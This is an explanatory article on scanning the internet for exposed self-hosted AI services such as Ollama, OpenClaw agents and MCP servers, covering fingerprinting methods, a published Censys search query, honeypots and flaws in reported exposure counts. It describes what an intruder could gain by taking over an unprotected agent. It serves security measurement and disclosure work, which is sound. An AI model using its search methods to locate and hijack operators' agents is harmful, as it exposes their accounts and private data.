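# Scanning the internet for exposed AI agents, and publishing the results without contacting their operators

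## Exposed AI services and the people who look for them

A self-hosted AI service is AI software that a person or organisation runs on their own or a rented machine instead of using it through an AI company's website. Hundreds of thousands of these services are exposed, meaning anyone on the internet can reach them. Security companies and academic researchers look for them by scanning, which involves trying a very large number of internet addresses, recording which ones respond, and using the responses to identify the software running there. They then publish the results, usually as a count, sometimes with a map or the search query that produced them.

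An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as running commands or sending email. When agents are exposed on the internet, often nobody tells the operators, the people who run them. Suppose a researcher finds several thousand exposed agents, some of which might obey a stranger. Operators who read security news would be warned by an article about the agents, but attackers would also learn that such agents are worth looking for. Writing to every operator first would be slow, and in many cases the researcher has only a network address and no name. What, if anything, does the researcher owe the operators before publishing?

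That question is partly ethical and partly legal, but much of the answer depends on technical facts about how a private assistant becomes reachable from anywhere in the world and what a stranger could do with it.

### How a service ends up on the public internet

Machines on the internet find each other by IP address, a number that tells the network where to deliver data. IPv4, the older and still dominant kind, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for one computer to try them all. One machine can run many programs, so each message also carries a port, a number up to 65,535 that determines which program receives it. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, uses port 11434. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, uses 18789. A program is listening on a port when it waits for messages there. The messages relevant here are mostly web requests, the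 kind a browser sends to fetch a page. The sender names a page or an operation, and the program sends back an answer.

A program that listens on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address a machine uses for messages to itself, can be reached only by other programs on the same machine. If it listens on 0.0.0.0 instead, which stands for all of the machine's network interfaces, messages from outside can reach it too, unless a router or firewall blocks them.

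According to its documentation, Ollama listens on the loopback address by default, so only programs on the same machine can reach it. To use the model from a laptop in the next room, an operator only has to set the OLLAMA_HOST variable to 0.0.0.0 and restart the program. A home router normally blocks unsolicited connections from outside, so only devices on the home network can reach the model. If the operator makes the same change on a rented server with a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can reach it, and nothing looks different to the operator.

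*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), a study that found 320,102 publicly accessible language-model services, describes Ollama as public by default. Ollama's documentation contradicts this and is more accurate for an ordinary installation. But the study is right that Ollama's interface requires no password, which is what makes exposure harmful. Once the address Ollama listens on is changed to a public one, anyone who can reach it can use it.

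OpenClaw's defaults are more guarded but also more complicated. According to its *Security* page, the agent listens only on loopback on a regular machine, with a deliberate exception for containers, the sealed packages in which many people install server software. Inside a container the default is 0.0.0.0, because otherwise nothing outside the container could connect. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure* page, the program won't start on a non-local address unless the operator has set up a login. Docker, the best-known container software, creates a further risk, according to the same page. It sends traffic for a container's published ports through its own forwarding rules, so an operator can write a firewall rule for the machine and wrongly believe the port is closed.

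*ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents and uses OpenClaw as its test case, attributes the exposure to Docker misconfiguration, cloud deployment and explicit user choice. The last is understandable, because people want to reach their assistant when they are away from home. Censys, an American company that continuously scans the internet and sells access to the results, reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the project recommended an encrypted tunnel for this, but some operators put the agent directly on the internet anyway. Most of the agents that Censys saw at the end of January 2026 still required a secret token before a visitor could do anything.

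### What a stranger could do

Self-hosted AI services differ from public web pages, which strangers can read without harming anyone because the owners published them for that purpose. The services also differ a good deal from one another.

Model servers such as Ollama are the simplest kind of exposed AI service. A stranger who reaches an unprotected one can run the model at the operator's expense. According to *Unveiling the Landscape*, they can also delete or copy the models and, through a flaw in some versions, run commands on the machine. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of the security research group SentinelLABS and Censys, recorded 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, although a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Nearly half of the hosts had tool-calling, a feature that lets a model request actions such as running code or querying another system. Some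 other program has to carry out those requests, so the number of hosts that would run code for a stranger could be much lower.

An agent already has that other program attached. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw works. A program called the gateway runs on the operator's machine and connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. When a message arrives, the gateway collects the chat history, the agent's skills and the list of permitted tools, and then calls a language model. The default agent can do coding tasks and run programs on the host. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists what else an agent needs to be useful as an assistant, including paid access to language models, logins for the user's online accounts, and local files. It also reports that people entrust such agents with jobs as serious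 as trading stocks. According to OpenClaw's documentation, anyone who holds the gateway's shared token or password has the operator's full powers.

An exposed agent matters more than an exposed web page because someone who takes over an agent also gets its accounts on other services. The intruder can read the owner's mail and write to the owner's colleagues, using a machine and a login that those services already trust. Someone who breaks into an ordinary website can deface it or copy what is stored there, but the damage often ends with that server. Web servers sometimes hold passwords too, but an agent can hardly work without them.

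MCP servers raise the same worry less obviously. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that provides some of them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) traces the servers' weak security to the protocol's history. Its developers meant it for programs on a single machine, where a login adds little, and web access came later without stronger security defaults. A client that connects can request a list of the available tools and then call them. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* explains that some of these servers work as privileged proxies. Such a server requires no credentials from the caller. It uses its own stored password to query a database or an issue tracker and returns the result, so the caller gets the data without needing or seeing the password.

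In April 2026, Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 8,758 addresses. Of these services, 687 offered system control, including command execution. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) confirmed 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55% let any client use their tools without logging in. Some of those are surely open on purpose, since a server that only searches public documentation needs no password. Wiz points out that a well-built server can show its list of tools to everyone while refusing unauthorised calls. Alarming tool names are therefore only limited evidence that outsiders can use the tools.

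The leading workflow tool, n8n, began as a way to automate office routines and now also connects AI models to services such as Slack, Google Drive and company databases. Hinton (2026) explains in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* that n8n stores the credentials for everything it connects to, so one break-in can give an attacker access to many services. LiteLLM, which passes requests on to several AI companies' models, carries a similar risk. Censys (2026) warned in a preview of its annual report that one compromised LiteLLM server exposes the operator's keys for all of those companies.

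### The scale in 2026

The broadest recent count comes from the full version of that report, the fifth annual State of the Internet Report, which Censys (2026) released in October. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*, Censys found AI-related software exposed at 267,915 IP addresses in July 2026, up 63% from 164,088 in October 2025. The count covers 44 products, of which n8n is the most common, with 113,926 hosts. OpenClaw is second, with more than 54,000 control panels according to Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, though published totals for OpenClaw vary widely.

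The exactness of these figures is a little misleading. Censys's preview had reported over 294,000 addresses, up from about 183,000, and 43 products. In the final report, both address counts were roughly a tenth lower, but the growth rate was almost the same. The growth rate therefore seems more reliable than the counts.

The report also doesn't treat exposure as proof that a system is vulnerable or that anyone has broken into it. Hinton repeats this caveat, but headlines tend to leave it out. Censys could read the version number on 89% of the exposed n8n servers, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw, meaning one that scores 9.0 or more on the industry's ten-point severity scale. An old version number shows that an operator has fallen behind on updates, but it doesn't prove that a stranger could get in, because some of the flaws can be exploited only under particular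 settings.

### Who scans, and whom they find

Surveys of this kind were beyond most researchers until 2013. With Nmap, the usual tool, covering the public address space took weeks or a great many machines. Then Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013), in *ZMap*, presented a free scanner that could check one port on every public IPv4 address in under 45 minutes, from a single machine, over 1,300 times faster than Nmap. ZMap saves time by keeping no record of its own traffic. It sends one packet to each address in a random order, and tells real replies from noise by a code it placed in the outgoing packet. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, had been running since 2009, and Censys joined it in 2015 with weekly scans of 11 protocols. Ten years later Censys was scanning all day for some 200 protocols across every port, as Durumeric, Clark and colleagues describe in *Censys*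 (2025). By then scanning was routine. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Years of ZMap*, counted 307 research papers built on ZMap data and traced more than a third of all internet-wide scan traffic to the tool. (Zakir Durumeric, who appears on all three papers, is also the chief executive of Censys, so the best-informed account of scanning comes from someone who sells it.)

Most people looking for exposed AI services no longer need to scan the internet themselves. They can search the records of a scanning service, such as Censys, Shodan, the Chinese search engine FOFA or the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation. Academic teams also use these records, and often send their own requests to confirm what they have found. Attackers have used such services to pick targets, which is partly why Censys now limits what different customers can see. But Censys concedes in its annual report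 that "Anything Censys can see, a threat actor conducting reconnaissance can see as well."

The operator of an exposed agent may be a hobbyist, a company, or an employee whose company doesn't know the software is running. Durumeric told Sabin that firms were struggling to keep track of their software even before their staff began building AI applications. Occasionally the operator is an attacker who put the agent there to use in an attack. The vendor, which writes and publishes the software, can fix a flaw or choose a safer default for everyone at once, but usually has no list of the people who installed it. The hosting provider, which rents out the machine, knows who its customer is. Many countries also have a national response team, a public body that handles security incidents and can pass warnings along. Several governments, including the United Kingdom's, already use scan data to notify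 organisations at risk.

A researcher who wants to reach an operator often has to go through one of these parties, because the public registration record for an address names whoever holds the block of addresses. That is commonly the hosting provider for a rented server and the telephone or cable company for a home connection. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports that about 70% of some 134,000 exposed industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps and power equipment, were on consumer and mobile networks. Records for those networks often lead to the carrier, and a researcher may have no reliable way to find the owner. Nobody has published an equally careful figure for AI services. But The Hacker News (2026) reported that the Ollama hosts in the SentinelLABS survey also span cloud and residential networks, so their operators are probably not much easier to find.

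*Ten Years of ZMap*, written by the people who made mass scanning easy, lists good practices that include disclosing security problems responsibly and advises scanners to "consider notifying vulnerable system owners". The paper recommends the list as a starting point and states explicitly that it is not a set of requirements.

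## How a scan recognises an AI service

A scan of the whole internet finds hundreds of millions of programs that respond to anyone who connects, and only a small fraction of them are AI software. Researchers pick out the AI services by their fingerprints, which are features of a server's response, such as its page title, a header or its format, that identify the software the server runs. A good fingerprint appears in nearly every copy of the program, so that the search misses few of them, and in almost no other software, so that it returns few false positives.

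False positives are easier to measure than missed servers, because a researcher can check each result. Missed servers don't appear in the results, and nobody has a complete list to compare against. Researchers therefore tend to publish a figure for false positives but not for misses.

### From an open port to a name

The scanner starts by sending a packet that requests a connection to one port. If a program is listening there, the machine accepts, and the port counts as open. An open port 11434 is weak evidence of Ollama, because any program can use any port and some firewalls accept connections on every port even when no program is listening.

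Next the scanner completes the connection and sends a request in a protocol that the program might support. For most AI services this is a web request for the front page. If the connection is encrypted, the server first presents a certificate, a file that ties an encryption key to a name. The server answers the request with a status code, such as 200 for success or 401 if the visitor hasn't logged in. It also sends headers, which are labelled lines of information about the response, and a body, which is usually the page itself. The scanner stores all of this with the address, the port and the time.

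Someone who has examined a known copy of the program then writes a rule, such as "the page title contains 'Open WebUI'", and applies it to the stored responses. Servers whose responses match are only candidates at this stage.

A careful researcher confirms the candidates by sending a request that only the right program would answer properly. An Ollama server returns its version number or list of models at documented paths. An MCP server responds to an opening *initialize* message with its protocol version and capabilities. A website that merely mentions MCP returns an error or an ordinary page. A valid reply also shows that the server is still running, which a stored record can't show.

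### Strengths and weaknesses of each feature

The page title is the text that a browser shows on its tab. It is easy to search for, and it is usually still visible behind a reverse proxy (a server that passes requests on to another server), because the proxy forwards the page unchanged. Title searches fail when the vendor renames the product or the operator edits the page. A short or common title also matches unrelated websites.

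Headers can name the server software or carry a field that belongs to one protocol, such as the *mcp-session-id* field that MCP servers can send. But a proxy may add, remove or rewrite headers, so the scanner may record the proxy's details instead of the agent's. *A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data* (2026) lists reverse proxies and operators who suppress identifying text among the reasons identifying details in scan data are often incomplete or noisy.

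Most web programs also have an icon for the browser tab. Scanning services reduce the icon file to a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so identical icons have identical hashes. An icon search works in any language and often works on a login page. It stops working when the vendor changes the logo, and it can't distinguish the original program from a fork (an independent version built from the same code) that keeps the icon. A title search can miss a fork that has a different name. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), for example, covers a variant named QClaw, which a search for "OpenClaw" could easily miss.

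A researcher can search the body for a phrase or compare a hash of the whole page. A phrase can still match after small edits to the page, but changing one character produces a different ordinary hash, so a new release usually needs a new one. Many pages also load script and style files whose names contain a code derived from their contents. Those names can reveal the exact release if the researcher has collected them for every release.

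A certificate helps identify a service when the software or its operator has put the product's name in it. Many certificates contain only the operator's domain name, and a service without encryption has none. A response that matches a known interface is the strongest evidence, because a program is unlikely to reproduce a whole protocol by accident. To get that response, the researcher has to send a more specific request than a visitor to the front page would, and a server that requires a login first may not give a recognisable answer.

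Hunt.io, a company that sells searches of its own scan data, tried most of these features on OpenClaw. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) gives the following results:

| Feature | Ports searched | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Page title | All | 17,590 |
| Hash of the headers | Two default ports | 8,260 |
| Names of style files | Two default ports | 8,206 |
| Names of script files | Two default ports | 8,164 |
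| Length of the page in bytes | Two default ports | 7,619 |
| Hash of the page body | Two default ports | 6,801 to 6,839 |
| Certificate fingerprint | Two default ports | 189 |

The title search found more than twice as many agents as any other search, mostly because Hunt.io ran it on every port and searched for the other features only on the two ports it treats as OpenClaw's defaults. On port 18789 alone, the title search found 8,258 agents, almost exactly as many as the header search. The body hash looks weaker, with about 17% fewer matches. Hunt.io also tried a fuzzy hash, designed to tolerate small changes to the page, but it found no more agents than one of the ordinary hashes.

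The choice of port therefore matters more than the choice between title and headers. Nearly half of Hunt.io's matches were on ports 80 and 443, the standard ports for websites, often behind a proxy. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found over a quarter of Ollama servers on ports other than the default, some on a neighbouring number such as 11435, which Censys suspects is an attempt to hide. A search limited to the default port misses all of these servers, and a broader search may miss some too. Durumeric and colleagues (2025) estimate that Censys sees 98% of services on the ten most popular ports but only 62% across all ports. Results also depend on the scanner's location, since some servers are visible from one network and not from another. Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues ran the same scans from seven networks and found that a single location missed an average of 1.6% to 8.4% of ordinary web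 servers.

A tunnel hides a service more thoroughly. With Cloudflare Tunnel, the operator's machine opens an outgoing connection to Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic, and visitors connect to Cloudflare instead of to the machine. Thousands of customers can share one Cloudflare address, so Cloudflare uses the hostname in each request (the name a person would type into a browser) to decide where to send it. A scanner that has only the numerical address never reaches the agent. Censys says many OpenClaw operators reportedly use such tunnels, but nobody has published a reliable figure. Anyone who learns the hostname can still connect to the agent unless the operator has added a login.

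### OpenClaw under three names

OpenClaw was unusually awkward to search for in January 2026 because it had three names in one week. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, had launched it as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. The project became Moltbot on 27 January, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and then OpenClaw by the end of that week.

Renaming a project doesn't rename the copies that people have already installed. Each copy shows the title that came with its release until the operator updates it. On 31 January Censys therefore searched for the control panel's earlier titles:

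`host.services.endpoints.http.html_title: {"Moltbot Control", "clawdbot Control"}`

The first half of the query matches any machine that returned a web page with either title. The second half applies the same test to Censys's separate records of websites it reaches by hostname. Together, the two halves returned 21,639 agents.

Censys's query doesn't include "OpenClaw Control". In Hunt.io's results, published three days later, 68.9% of the agents with a recognisable title still used the Clawdbot name, 22.3% used Moltbot and 8.8% used OpenClaw. The query would have missed that 8.8%, and probably a smaller share on 31 January, when the OpenClaw name had only just appeared. A search for OpenClaw alone would have missed more than nine in ten.

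If a copy still has the title Clawdbot, its operator probably hasn't updated it since the first renaming. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* mistakes the three names for competing forks and suggests that Clawdbot's large share may make it the best maintained of them. The search itself worked well, but the mistake came from not knowing the project's history.

A title also can't show whether an agent is protected, because the control panel has the same title whether or not it requires a token.

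### Decoys

Some of the servers in any scan result are honeypots, decoys set up to record what visitors and attackers do. A honeypot has to show the fingerprint of the service it imitates, or it won't attract anyone. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes one built to record attacks on exposed language-model servers, so at least some of the "exposed Ollama servers" in scan data are there for research.

The number of decoys, or honeypots, may be very large. In September 2025 Censys found Ollama on about 21,100 machines, more than half of them in a single Amazon network. Over 70% of the machines in that network ran 49 or more services each. At Hetzner, the next largest host, no machine ran more than 26. People who want to chat with a language model rarely run fifty unrelated services on the same machine, so Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were honeypots. It removed every machine with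 more than 45 services from its count, which left about 10,600.

So one filtering rule halved the count. The rule is reasonable but crude, since it would remove a real server that happened to be very busy and keep a decoy that imitated only Ollama. Scanners can also recognise some decoys by their default responses. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypot research, describes a study that wrote 20 signatures for the default responses of open-source honeypots and found over 19,000 honeypots. But the survey reports that honeypots evade detection much better once their owners change those defaults, so a decoy built with any care will probably pass for a real server.

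### Confirming MCP servers

MCP servers are harder to find than OpenClaw because they have no usual port and often no front page with a title. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, by Huijun Zhou and colleagues, first searched FOFA and Shodan for traces of the protocol, including header fields such as *mcp-session-id*, hostnames that mention MCP, and the names of standard MCP commands. They excluded ordinary web pages, since thousands of sites discuss MCP without running it. After removing duplicates, they had 28,715 combinations of address and port.

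In the second step, a script sent each candidate server the *initialize* message and kept the server only if its reply was well formed and had the features of the protocol. That left 7,973 servers, or 28% of the candidates. Two of the researchers independently reviewed a random sample of 100 confirmed servers and found one false positive, a service whose reply resembled an MCP handshake but which had no valid tools.

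One error in 100 is a good result, but it gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 5.4%, so up to about 430 of the 7,973 could be false positives, which is still a small error for a survey of this kind.

The sample of 100 can't show how many servers the study missed, because it was drawn only from servers that had passed the test. A server could have been missed in the search or in the test. FOFA and Shodan may never have recorded it, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks (relay services like Cloudflare's) may be absent. Or the test may have rejected it because it was offline that day or answered in an unusual way. If 5% of the 20,742 rejected candidates were real MCP servers, the study would have missed over a thousand, and the review of 100 would have had the same result.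 Estimating the number missed would require reviewing a sample of the rejected candidates and testing the search against a list of MCP servers from another source.

Such a list could come from sources like the eleven used in Nicolás Padilla's *Exposed by Design*. Three were the scanning services Censys, FOFA and Shodan. Seven were places where developers announce or publish their work: the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, the software registries npm and PyPI, and the MCP directories Smithery, glama.ai and pulsemcp.com. The last was the public log of newly issued certificates, which Padilla searched for names containing "mcp". These sources supply hostnames, which are useful because many developers put their MCP servers on shared platforms such as Vercel or Railway, where a scanner that has only the numerical address has the same difficulty as with a tunnel.

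The wider search produced many weak leads, because packages in a registry often link to a project page and many MCP packages run only on the user's own machine. In each of the four runs of July 2026, Padilla's tool collected up to 4,110 candidates and confirmed at most 464. It confirmed 640 different servers across all the runs, whereas a Censys search in May had returned roughly 21,000. Padilla treats the 640 as a lower bound.

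Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it completed the handshake and returned a success code. If a server responded that a login was required, Padilla kept it as a candidate but didn't test it further. This rule excludes some of the best-protected servers from the measurements of protection. Padilla reports that 91.8% of the 414 servers in the later tests lacked OAuth, the standard web login system that MCP has adopted. Among Zhou and colleagues' confirmed servers, which include many that require a login, about 70% lacked it. The two studies differ in other ways, but the confirmation rule very likely accounts for part of the gap.

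### Fifteen programs at once

Zhou and Padilla each looked for one protocol. A survey of many programs needs a separate fingerprint for each, and a few poor ones can distort the total. In *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) catalogued features of 15 programs, including default ports, page titles, headers, icon hashes and known paths, and turned them into FOFA searches. They checked sample results, rewrote the searches that returned irrelevant servers, and counted 320,102 services in April 2025. The paper is the journal version of *Unveiling the Landscape*, which gave the same total but no error rate. The journal version reports an average false positive rate of 2.8%, based on a manual check of samples, but doesn't give the sample sizes.

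Some of the survey's other figures suggest that 2.8% is too low. The catalogue identifies Jan, a chat program, by the title "Jan" and port 1337. Yet 28,421 of the 28,445 matches were on port 443, the normal port for encrypted websites, and at most one was on 1337. The title is weak evidence, since "Jan" also appears in the titles of personal websites and pages about January. Only 1.84% of the matches responded to requests that Jan's interface should accept. Some real copies of Jan surely sit behind a proxy on port 443, but it's unlikely that nearly all of them do. If half of the Jan matches are wrong, those errors alone make up more than 4% of the survey's total.

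A different problem with the Ollama figures is that they may include many decoys. Ollama accounts for 155,423 of the services, almost half, but only 32,355 were on its default port. More than 110,000 were on ports outside the ten most common in the survey. After removing likely honeypots, Censys found most Ollama servers on the default port. Machines that answer on many ports would produce the pattern in FOFA's data, and Censys's experience suggests that many such machines are decoys. Hou and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and their data can't confirm it or rule it out.

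Hou and colleagues tested the Ollama records with live requests. In a first sample of 877, 35% responded, but many of the replies were generic text with no information about a model. They call these template responses and suspect default settings, placeholders or defences against probing. Excluding these, the response rate was 15%. They then tried all 155,423 records and got a response from 14.69%. The rest may include servers that had gone offline, refused the request or never ran Ollama, and the live test can't separate these groups. The 2.8% error rate doesn't help much here, because the manual check seems to have established what software a record described, not whether the server still answered.

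The check for generic replies appears to have changed the results a great deal. In the preprint, about 75% of a sample of 384 Ollama services returned a list of their models, compared with 4.5% in the journal version, where every service was tested.

The total can also mislead for two reasons besides faulty matching. First, it includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general tool for writing and running Python code, and 4,526 matches for FastAPI, a general toolkit for building web services. A search can identify both correctly without finding any AI. Second, 6,206 of the records belong to one domain on two addresses, where FOFA's data show eight different AI programs. Hou and colleagues think an automated hosting system created these records from a template. Even if that is wrong, it would be odd to count them as 6,206 separate operators.

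Even with an accurate catalogue, a scan finds only the programs listed in it. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a search based on known signatures misses new or obscure software, and a survey from April 2025 could not have included OpenClaw, which came later.

### Stored records and live requests

Running Censys's OpenClaw query sends nothing to the operators' machines, because Censys has already made the requests. Zhou, Padilla and Hou all went on to send their own requests, which is called active probing.

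Stored records are convenient but often out of date. According to Censys's *The Importance of Poppin’ Fresh Data*, about a third of the services listed by FOFA and Netlas are duplicates, and only 25% of Shodan's and 0.7% of ZoomEye's had been scanned again within two days, compared with all of Censys's own. Censys is judging its competitors here, and it puts its own accuracy at 92%, but academic results also point this way. When Zhou and Hou contacted the candidates they had taken from FOFA and Shodan, they could not confirm most of them.

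Searching stored records also involves some intrusion, because even if the researcher doesn't touch anyone's machine, the company that collected the records did. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) examined how Censys, Shodan, FOFA and ZoomEye scan. An operator who looks up the source of a Censys scan finds Censys's name and an address for complaints. For FOFA and ZoomEye, the operator finds only the name of a cloud provider, so they can't tell who sent the scan or easily opt out. Some of the scanners also do much more than fetch a front page. The study's decoys recorded ZoomEye logging in to file servers and listing the files, and Shodan requesting pages that hold the settings and live pictures of internet cameras.

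In active probing, the researcher is directly responsible for each request. Fetching a front page is what any visitor does, an MCP handshake goes a little further, and requesting a list of tools goes further still. Censys sent two questions to the roughly 10,600 Ollama servers left after filtering. About 1,500 answered at least one, and each answer used computing time that the operator was paying for. Hou and colleagues were uneasy about the scale of their probing, so they began with the sample of 877 Ollama servers. Once they had judged the requests safe, they sent them to all 155,423.

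## What a count of exposed systems measures

When a fingerprint match is correct, a scan shows that a particular program answered at a particular address. News reports about scans often claim more than that. *Beyond the Hype*, a survey published on 9 February 2026 by the American security-rating company SecurityScorecard, counted 40,214 exposed OpenClaw agents. Techzine's headline for its report on the survey, *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, described all of them as vulnerable. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) called 63% of them exploitable and treated another figure, 549, as a sign that intruders had already broken into some.

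Reports like these merge five different claims about an agent:

1. It is reachable, so a stranger can connect to it and get an answer.
2. It is reachable without a login, so the stranger can also use it.
3. It runs a version with a known flaw.
4. It is exploitable in practice, given its settings and what its operator does.
5. It is compromised, meaning that an intruder has already got in.

A scan can establish the first of these for thousands of agents at once. The others need more evidence, and they don't follow from one another. An agent with a login may have a flaw that lets an attacker bypass it, and an agent that nobody can reach from outside may still be exploitable.

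### From reachable to compromised

Censys counted 21,639 reachable OpenClaw agents on 31 January, most of which required a token. Figures for agents without a login are scarcer and much smaller. *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, a University of Hong Kong security alert that used OpenClaw's first name, put the number at more than 900. SecurityScorecard's survey mentions weak or missing logins but doesn't count them.

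A login can also be too weak to protect the system. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study by Cruz for the security-rating company Bitsight, found that the program accepted the single letter "a" as a token. Releases from before the program was renamed OpenClaw let operators turn the login off completely. Even in later releases, an operator can remove the protection by accident by putting a reverse proxy on the same machine, because OpenClaw then treats every visitor as a local user.

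Some tests for a login miss certain kinds. Paganini (2026) reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. Some of the other 98% may still have required a login. With an HTTP gate, the server normally sends the page only after the visitor logs in. OpenClaw sends its control panel to any visitor and then asks for a token, so a test for HTTP gates would probably count a protected OpenClaw agent as unprotected.

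SecurityScorecard relied partly on page titles to find agents with known flaws. It found 9,280 panels titled "Clawdbot Control", 9,048 titled "Moltbot Control" and 5,177 titled "OpenClaw Control". OpenClaw's developers fixed three serious flaws in a release on 29 January, at about the time the software was last renamed, so the 78% of panels with an older name were probably unpatched. Panels with the newest name may be out of date too.

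It is harder to tell from a scan whether an attacker could use those flaws. The best known of the three, CVE-2026-25253, can be exploited only if the operator opens a malicious link, even on an exposed agent. The University of Toronto warns in its *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* that agents listening only on the loopback address, which an internet scan can't find, are also vulnerable, because the connection comes from the operator's own browser. The other two flaws concern OpenClaw's macOS app and its use of Docker, so they don't affect every installation. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* nevertheless presents its scan results as a measure of systems affected by CVE-2026-25253.

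The evidence for compromise is the weakest. SecurityScorecard wrote that 549 agents "correlated" with earlier breaches. Later in the report, it explains that this means the organisation hosting the agent appears in records of past data breaches. For an agent on a rented machine, that organisation may be a large cloud company, and a breach there years ago would not be evidence that the agent was compromised. SecurityScorecard has since revised the figure to 53,300 agents, more than the 42,900 addresses it lists in the same summary.

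In at least one reported compromise, someone offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000 in February 2026, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The main selling point was the executive's OpenClaw assistant, which held private conversations and keys to other accounts. VentureBeat doesn't report how the seller got in, so the case shows how valuable an agent can be to an intruder, but not that intruders were using exposed control panels to get in.

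### The missing denominator

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* preserves the survey's original figures: 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, 12,812 instances open to remote code execution (an attacker can run commands on the machine), and 63% of deployments "vulnerable".

SecurityScorecard doesn't define an instance. There were 1.4 of them for each address, which would make sense if the company counted a machine more than once when it answered on several ports. The choice of unit changes the result:

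| 12,812 as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| 40,214 instances | 32% |
| 28,663 addresses | 45% |

Neither result is close to 63%, which would be about 25,300 instances or about 18,100 addresses, depending on which the figure refers to. Both numbers are far above 12,812, so "vulnerable" must cover more than remote code execution.

The 63% may cover every panel with an older title. There were 18,328 of those, equal to 63.9% of the addresses, which is close. But that calculation divides panels by addresses, and SecurityScorecard doesn't say that it did this. Infosecurity Magazine also gives a figure of 1,493 instances "with known vulnerabilities", which is confusing because the 12,812 were supposed to have them too. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), which checked the survey's claims against OpenClaw's code, lists the 63% as unverifiable, and that seems right.

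The survey no longer includes the 63% figure. SecurityScorecard now reports 15,200 agents open to remote code execution and 42,900 addresses, and divides the first number by the second to call 35.4% of deployments vulnerable. Calculated the same way, the original share was 45%. HealSecurity's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* already had the new numbers when it described the research as "released today", so the share fell by nearly ten percentage points before more than a few operators could have repaired their agents. It fell because the number of addresses grew by half while the number of agents open to remote code execution grew by only 19%.

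The survey's network figures are also inconsistent. It has 4,574 addresses whose network is known, but its entries for the ten largest networks among them total 7,122. Each address should belong to one network, so the list must double-count addresses or combine figures from different dates. SecurityScorecard also writes that "These aren't test instances or honeypots" without describing how it checked. Cruz quotes a researcher who had set up a honeypot on OpenClaw's default port, so at least one decoy existed.

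### Tracing the OpenClaw totals

By the summer of 2026, published totals of exposed OpenClaw systems ranged from about 20,000 to more than 600,000. Some of the difference is real growth. Censys saw the number rise from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week in January. But much of the difference comes from what people searched for and how they counted.

*135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) gives a much higher SecurityScorecard total for February than the survey does. Two March totals come from searches of Censys. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran one during an interview with VentureBeat, and CyberDesserts ran the other, reported in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). The security company Cyera took the May figures in *Claw Chain* (2026) from two other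 scanning services.

| Date in 2026 | Total | Unit | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Instances | Censys; two older page titles; query published |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances over 13 days | Cruz; daily scans of the default port |
| 9 February | 40,214 | Instances, on 28,663 addresses | SecurityScorecard; icon search |
| By 12 February | Over 135,000 | Instances, undefined | SecurityScorecard, as reported by Constantinescu; no query |
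| 24 March | "Almost half a million" | Instances, undefined | Maor's Censys search, in VentureBeat; no query |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Instances | CyberDesserts' Censys search; four ports; query published |
| 15 May | About 65,000 and about 180,000 | Servers | Cyera; Shodan and ZoomEye |

The totals from Censys and CyberDesserts are the easiest to trace, because anyone with access to Censys can read the query and see what it would miss. Cruz gives no query but explains the method well enough for readers to interpret the result. The 30,000 figure is cumulative, so it includes agents that were online on 28 January and gone by 8 February.

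SecurityScorecard's count of 40,214 is partly traceable because the company published the icon hashes it searched for. But its account of how the count grew is misleading. SecurityScorecard writes that it watched the count rise from 24,034 to 40,214 during 24 hours of research, but the lower number came from a search for page titles and the higher one from a search for icons. Some of the increase may be new agents, though the change of method could account for all of it.

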